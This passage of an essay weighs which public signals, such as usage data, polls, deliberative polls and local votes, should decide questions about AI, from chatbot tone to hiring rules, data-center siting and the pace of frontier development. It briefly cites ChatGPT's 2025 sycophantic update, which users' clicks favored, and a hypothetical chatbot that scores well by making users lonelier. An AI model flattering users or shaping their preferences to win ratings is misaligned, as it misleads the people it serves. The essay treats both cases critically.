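Nonparticipants can learn more from the Japanese figures than this suggests. For support to fall from 69% to 29%, at least 58% of the original supporters must have changed their minds. A supporter who didn't take part therefore had some reason to think they would have changed their mind too. The evidence is often weaker. When Americans discussed AI glasses in 2025, the share who wanted no rules on using them in public fell from 36% to 24%, so the minimum who must have changed their minds was only about a third of that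 group.

Even strong evidence of this kind doesn't oblige anyone to obey the group, so Lafont's objection to giving it final power stands. Fishkin mainly replies that a government has to act on some majority's opinion, and an informed opinion is better than one based on headlines. Elected officials can adopt the group's advice without being bound by it. Fishkin and Bruce Ackerman have also proposed a national holiday called Deliberation Day, which no country has tried. The government would pay everyone to deliberate that day, so few people would have to accept the conclusions of a discussion they had missed.

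Ireland's compromise was to treat a citizens' assembly's judgment as evidence and leave the decision to voters. In 2017, an assembly of 99 citizens recommended ending the country's constitutional ban on abortion, and 66% of voters agreed in a referendum the next year. Similarly, Lafont thinks minorities should be able to make the majority think again by citing a deliberative poll as proof that people come round to the minority's view when they hear the arguments.

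### Those who bear the costs

According to the *all-affected principle*, everyone whose interests a decision affects should have a say in it. Robert Dahl defended a version in *After the Revolution?* (1970). Harry Brighouse and Marc Fleurbaey argued in *Democracy and Proportionality* (2010) that people's power over a decision should be proportional to their stake in it. By that standard, someone who will hear a data center's fans every night deserves more say than someone who will drive past twice a year.

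Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest similar methods for AI. Developers could choose the raters most exposed to a harm, who often know most about it. In a serious disagreement, developers could give all the weight to whoever objects most strongly. Copyright holders could have a veto over a chatbot that copies their stories, even if most users would enjoy it.

One problem is deciding who is affected. Robert Goodin argued in *Enfranchising All Affected Interests, and Its Alternatives* (2007) that this depends on what might be decided, so the principle that everyone affected should have a vote, taken literally, would give nearly everyone a vote on nearly everything.

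Another problem is that a veto can block something worth far more to other people than it costs those who object. Suppose a data center would cost each of 1,000 neighbors $3,000 in peace and property value, and benefit a million users by $20 each. The neighbors would lose $3 million and the users would gain $20 million. If each neighbor had a veto, and each were 99.9% likely to accept fair compensation, the chance that all of them would accept is only

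0.999^1,000 ≈ 37%

Any one of them could also hold out for a large share of the remaining $17 million.

But developers have a reason to exaggerate the $20 million and play down the $3 million. If neighbors can't refuse, a developer has little reason to find out what the project will cost them, or to pay for it. This is a good argument for letting the neighbors bargain as a group and accept or reject an offer by majority vote. A higher level of government could still override them, as it does when it takes land for a railway, as long as it compensates them and justifies the decision.

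### When preferences shouldn't settle the matter

All four positions take people's wants as given. Jon Elster's *Sour Grapes* (1983) is about *adaptive preferences*, wants that shrink to fit what is available without the person noticing, as when Aesop's fox decides that the grapes it can't reach are sour. Elster distinguished this from deliberately adjusting one's wants to what is possible, which may be wise.

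A warehouse worker who believes that every employer tracks its staff with AI may sincerely tell a pollster that tracking doesn't bother him. Elster's test is whether he was free to take an untracked job, because if he was, a lack of options can't explain his answer. A pollster could therefore compare his answer with those of workers who had been offered an untracked job at the same pay.

AI may also directly change what people want. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) argues that if developers judge a system only by how well it satisfies people's preferences, they can't tell whether it respects people or has shaped those preferences. A chatbot that made its users lonelier could score well because lonely people enjoyed talking to it.

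Officials could use this argument to dismiss any opinion they dislike as "adapted". Poor people's opinions would be the easiest to dismiss, because poor people have the fewest options. If officials suspect that a preference is adaptive, it is safer to offer the missing option and ask again.

Other theorists wanted to exclude some preferences because of their content. John Harsanyi thought morality should count everyone's preferences equally, but in *Morality and the Theory of Rational Behaviour* (1977) he left out those based on sadism, envy, resentment and malice. He reasoned that we count other people's preferences out of concern for them, and that this concern can't require us to help one person hurt another. In *Laundering Preferences* (1986), Goodin compared two approaches, filtering preferences before adding them up and filtering the results afterwards, as rights do.

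Suppose 55 of 100 people support a hiring tool that screens out a religious minority, 20 of them because they dislike the group. Harsanyi would exclude those 20, and the tool would lose 45 to 35. But an official would have to know who the 20 were, and they are unlikely to admit it. A right against religious discrimination would forbid the tool even if all 55 only wanted to save money. Ronald Dworkin called such rights "trumps" in *Taking Rights Seriously* (1977), because they override a majority's preferences without anyone having to examine its motives.

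*Full-Stack Alignment* (2025) criticizes every method of laundering preferences for bringing in values that don't come from the preferences themselves. The criticism is correct and also applies to rights, but it is a serious problem only for someone who hoped to make policy from preferences alone.

### Norms instead of preferences

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues apply this argument to AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems act as intended or as they should. They propose that an AI system should follow norms suited to its role and negotiated by the people with a stake in it. A good assistant, for example, would recognize when it doesn't know what a user wants, leave hard choices to the user, and refuse to harm other people.

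Ratings would still matter as evidence about the norm, because raters usually judge whether a response is helpful or harmless rather than whether they would enjoy it. If the parties couldn't agree, each could use its own system, as long as that did little harm to others. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues hope that where the harm was serious, people would at least agree on minimal safety standards, which should be easier than agreeing on how to rank every possible outcome.

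Kazeev and Phan (2026), in *Position*, reply that people with bad values can negotiate bad norms. Where bribery is normal, for instance, an assistant that followed local norms would help arrange bribes. They want developers to train AI for competence within fixed minimum standards of accuracy, honesty and lawfulness, and to accommodate differences in people's values only where those standards are met.

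But they defend the floor partly as what people would want from AI on reflection, so their argument still relies partly on preferences. They also concede that enforcement has to adjust to what users will tolerate. In their example, an assistant may write a persuasive sales pitch but not invent a customer's testimonial.

*Structuring the Space of Sociotechnical Alignment* (2026) raises a related worry that existing social norms may themselves be exclusionary or harmful, which is a problem for developers who copy whatever norms they find. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues partly avoid this problem by asking for norms that can be justified to each person affected.

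Because real negotiations among millions of people would be slow and expensive, *Resource Rational Contractualism Should Guide AI Alignment* (2025) proposes that AI systems use faster, less expensive methods to approximate what the parties would agree to. But an agreement that people would have made doesn't bind them as a real one does, as Dworkin argued against John Rawls's theory of justice in 1973. An estimate of what people would accept is therefore useful evidence, but it has no authority of its own.

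Others think preferences deserve more credit. In *The Non-Ideal Turn in AI Alignment*, Pattison (2025) argues that developers can improve models through comparisons and repeated repairs without first deciding what perfect justice requires. In a later article, Pattison adds that this approach has the advantage of directly targeting obvious harms.

ChatGPT's sycophantic update in 2025 gives each side some support. OpenAI didn't need a theory of justice to withdraw it. But users' clicks had favored the update, so someone had to decide that flattery was harmful regardless of the clicks. Preferences are very good evidence for most decisions about AI, but someone still has to judge which preferences should count and what they can't justify.

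### Four decisions

In these four cases, the signal that should count depends on the decision, though most decisions need more than one signal.

| Decision | Most informative | Most legitimate |
|---|---|---|
| A chatbot's default tone | Users' choices after weeks with each tone | Each user's own setting |
| A rule on AI in hiring | A deliberative poll, plus audits of the software | A law passed by elected legislators, within the limits of rights |
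| The site of a data center | A survey of everyone nearby about specific terms | A local vote on those terms |
| A limit on the pace of frontier development | Deliberative polls in many countries, plus experts' estimates of risk | Laws made by elected governments, and treaties between them |

#### A chatbot's default tone

The case for consumer sovereignty is strongest for decisions about a chatbot's tone, because tone mostly affects the person talking to it. The best evidence would come from giving each user a warm version and a neutral version for a few weeks each, in random order, and then asking which one they wanted to keep. That would be better evidence than a single thumbs-up, which only shows how the user felt about one response.

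Coyne thinks the company may choose the tone, because there is no correct answer and the company has a legitimate interest in how its product speaks. That seems right for the default, but users have a better claim to decide how a chatbot speaks to them in private. The company can set the default and still leave that decision to users if the setting is easy to find. But if the default is warm, 70% of users prefer it, and only one in ten of the others ever changes it, 27% of users end up with a tone they don't want. The company should therefore ask people to choose when they sign up.

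Users can decide a chatbot's tone, but not everything it tells them. A gentle chatbot can still tell a user that a business plan will fail. Coyne recommends letting a representative group of the public decide whether a chatbot should take positions on politically controversial questions, because the decision affects people who never use the product.

#### A rule on AI in hiring

Sales of hiring software show what employers want. The applicants it sorts don't buy it, and they can't easily refuse it if they need the job. Surveys are more useful here, and they show clear opposition to letting AI make the final hiring decision.

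A legislator needs more detail than this, such as whether people would accept slower hiring in return for a human review of every rejection. A deliberative poll could find out. But no survey can reveal whether a hiring program discriminates, because most applicants see only their own result. Finding out takes an audit. If an audit showed that the program passed 50% of applicants from one group and 35% from another, the second rate would be 70% of the first. Under guidelines that US agencies adopted in 1978, anything below 80% is a sign of possible discrimination.

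*Justifications for Democratizing AI Alignment and Their Prospects* (2025) describes ways to divide such work between the public and experts. For example, the public could identify the considerations that matter, and experts could add any that people had missed. Applicants might ask for explanations and a right of appeal, and auditors might add a test for hidden bias.

An elected legislature has the best claim to make the rule, because nearly everyone applies for a job at some point and is therefore affected. Its authority doesn't depend on following the best evidence. Colorado's legislators were entitled to replace their AI act before it took effect, even if the people who had deliberated about it disagreed. But no legislature is entitled to let employers reject applicants for their religion, however popular that would be.

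#### The site of a data center

A hearing is a poor guide to how many people object, and a ballot usually offers only yes or no. The most informative signal would be a survey of everyone who would live near the building, including people just outside the town's boundary. It would cover specific terms, such as a noise limit and a payment to each household.

A vote has more authority than that survey, but the county could use the survey to negotiate with the developer and then put the final terms to a vote. People outside the boundary would still have no vote, so the county should at least guarantee them the same noise limit and payments.

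Who should decide also depends on who is affected. Noise affects the neighbors, but higher electricity bills may affect everyone who buys power from the same company, so a state regulator is better placed than a town to decide who pays for new power lines.

The hardest case is residents who oppose a data center because they object to AI itself. Residents get a special say because they bear the local burdens, but they have no greater stake than other people in whether AI is good for humanity. If every town refused data centers because of objections to AI, towns would have made a national decision without a national vote. Still, voters don't have to give reasons, and officials who tried to discount votes with the "wrong" motives would have to guess which those were. It is better to respect the town's vote and let the state override it openly if the wider benefits seem large enough.

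#### The pace of frontier development

We can learn almost nothing from people's use of AI about whether they want a limit on the most advanced models, because they were never offered a slower pace. Surveys do ask about the pace, but an answer of "too fast" doesn't specify which models a government should limit, for how long, or what people would give up in return.

A deliberative poll could ask about a specific trade-off. Suppose, using invented figures, that most participants would accept a two-year delay in new medicines if it lowered the risk of an AI catastrophe by at least one percentage point. If experts' estimates of the reduction ranged from 0.1 to 3 points, the poll wouldn't settle the policy, but the remaining disagreement would be about the size of the reduction, which is a matter for experts, rather than about how much risk people would tolerate.

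Legitimacy is harder to find. A national legislature can limit the companies in its own country, and it has more authority than any poll. But an AI catastrophe or medical breakthrough would affect nearly everyone, and Americans are about 4% of the world's population. People in many other countries feel more positive about AI than Americans do, so a fair global vote might well favor a faster pace than an American vote would.

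No institution has clear authority to decide for the whole world. Treaties come closest, but many of the governments that would sign them were not fairly elected. The global citizens' assembly that Landemore proposes would be more representative, but Lafont's objection is especially strong here because a few hundred people would be speaking for eight billion. For now, such an assembly would be most useful as a source of evidence, with governments required to respond to it publicly.

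### Choosing the convenient signal

A decision-maker who can choose among signals after seeing them all can usually find one that agrees with her. Suppose each of four signals has an even chance of supporting what she wants. The chance that at least one does is

1 − 0.5⁴ ≈ 94%

In practice she hardly needs luck, because the pattern is predictable. Investors in AI cite use, and campaigners against it cite polls.

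If the decision determines which signal counts, people can abuse that rule by redescribing the decision. A governor can make the neighbors' votes seem irrelevant by calling a data center "national infrastructure", and an opponent can do the same to the benefits for everyone else by calling it "land use". Both descriptions are accurate, so people may end up arguing about what the decision is about instead of which signal counts.

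Companies can also overstate how much control they have given the public. Coyne warns of "responsibility laundering", in which a developer presents its raters as independent experts or representatives of the public but keeps control of the result. If the model then causes harm, the public seems to share the blame for choices it didn't make.

One safeguard is to commit to a method before anyone sees the results. A county could announce which residents it will survey, what it will ask, how much support it will require, and what it will do if support falls short. Medical researchers began to do something similar in 2000, when they started registering a trial's main outcome in advance. Robert Kaplan and Veronica Irvin (2015) examined large US-funded trials of treatments and supplements for heart disease. Of the trials published before 2000, 17 of 30 showed a significant benefit, compared with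 2 of 25 published afterwards. Other things changed over those years, but the drop is what we would expect if researchers had previously been able to choose the outcome that looked best.

Officials can still rig a method in advance if they can predict what it will find. A council that wants a project might schedule the vote for a month when few people turn out. Requiring supporters and opponents to agree on the method would help, since neither would knowingly accept one that favored the other.

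A strict commitment can also be a mistake. A survey question may prove misleading, or a developer may double the size of the building after the vote. Decision-makers need a way to depart from the method, and they should have to publish their reasons when they do. OpenAI did part of this in 2025 when it explained why it wouldn't adopt some changes its participants favored, but it hadn't announced beforehand what would count as a good enough reason.

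Since the 1990s, a similar rule, "comply or explain", has required British companies to meet a code of good management or explain why they haven't. Sridhar Arcot, Valentina Bruno and Antoine Faure-Grimaud (2010) found that companies departing from the code often gave investors standard explanations containing very little information. A government or AI company that rejects a public's answer should therefore have to publish the full results, identify the evidence that outweighed them, and state what would change its mind. For example, a council that overrides a vote because the town needs the tax revenue could publish the amount it expects and agree to reopen the decision if the money doesn't arrive.
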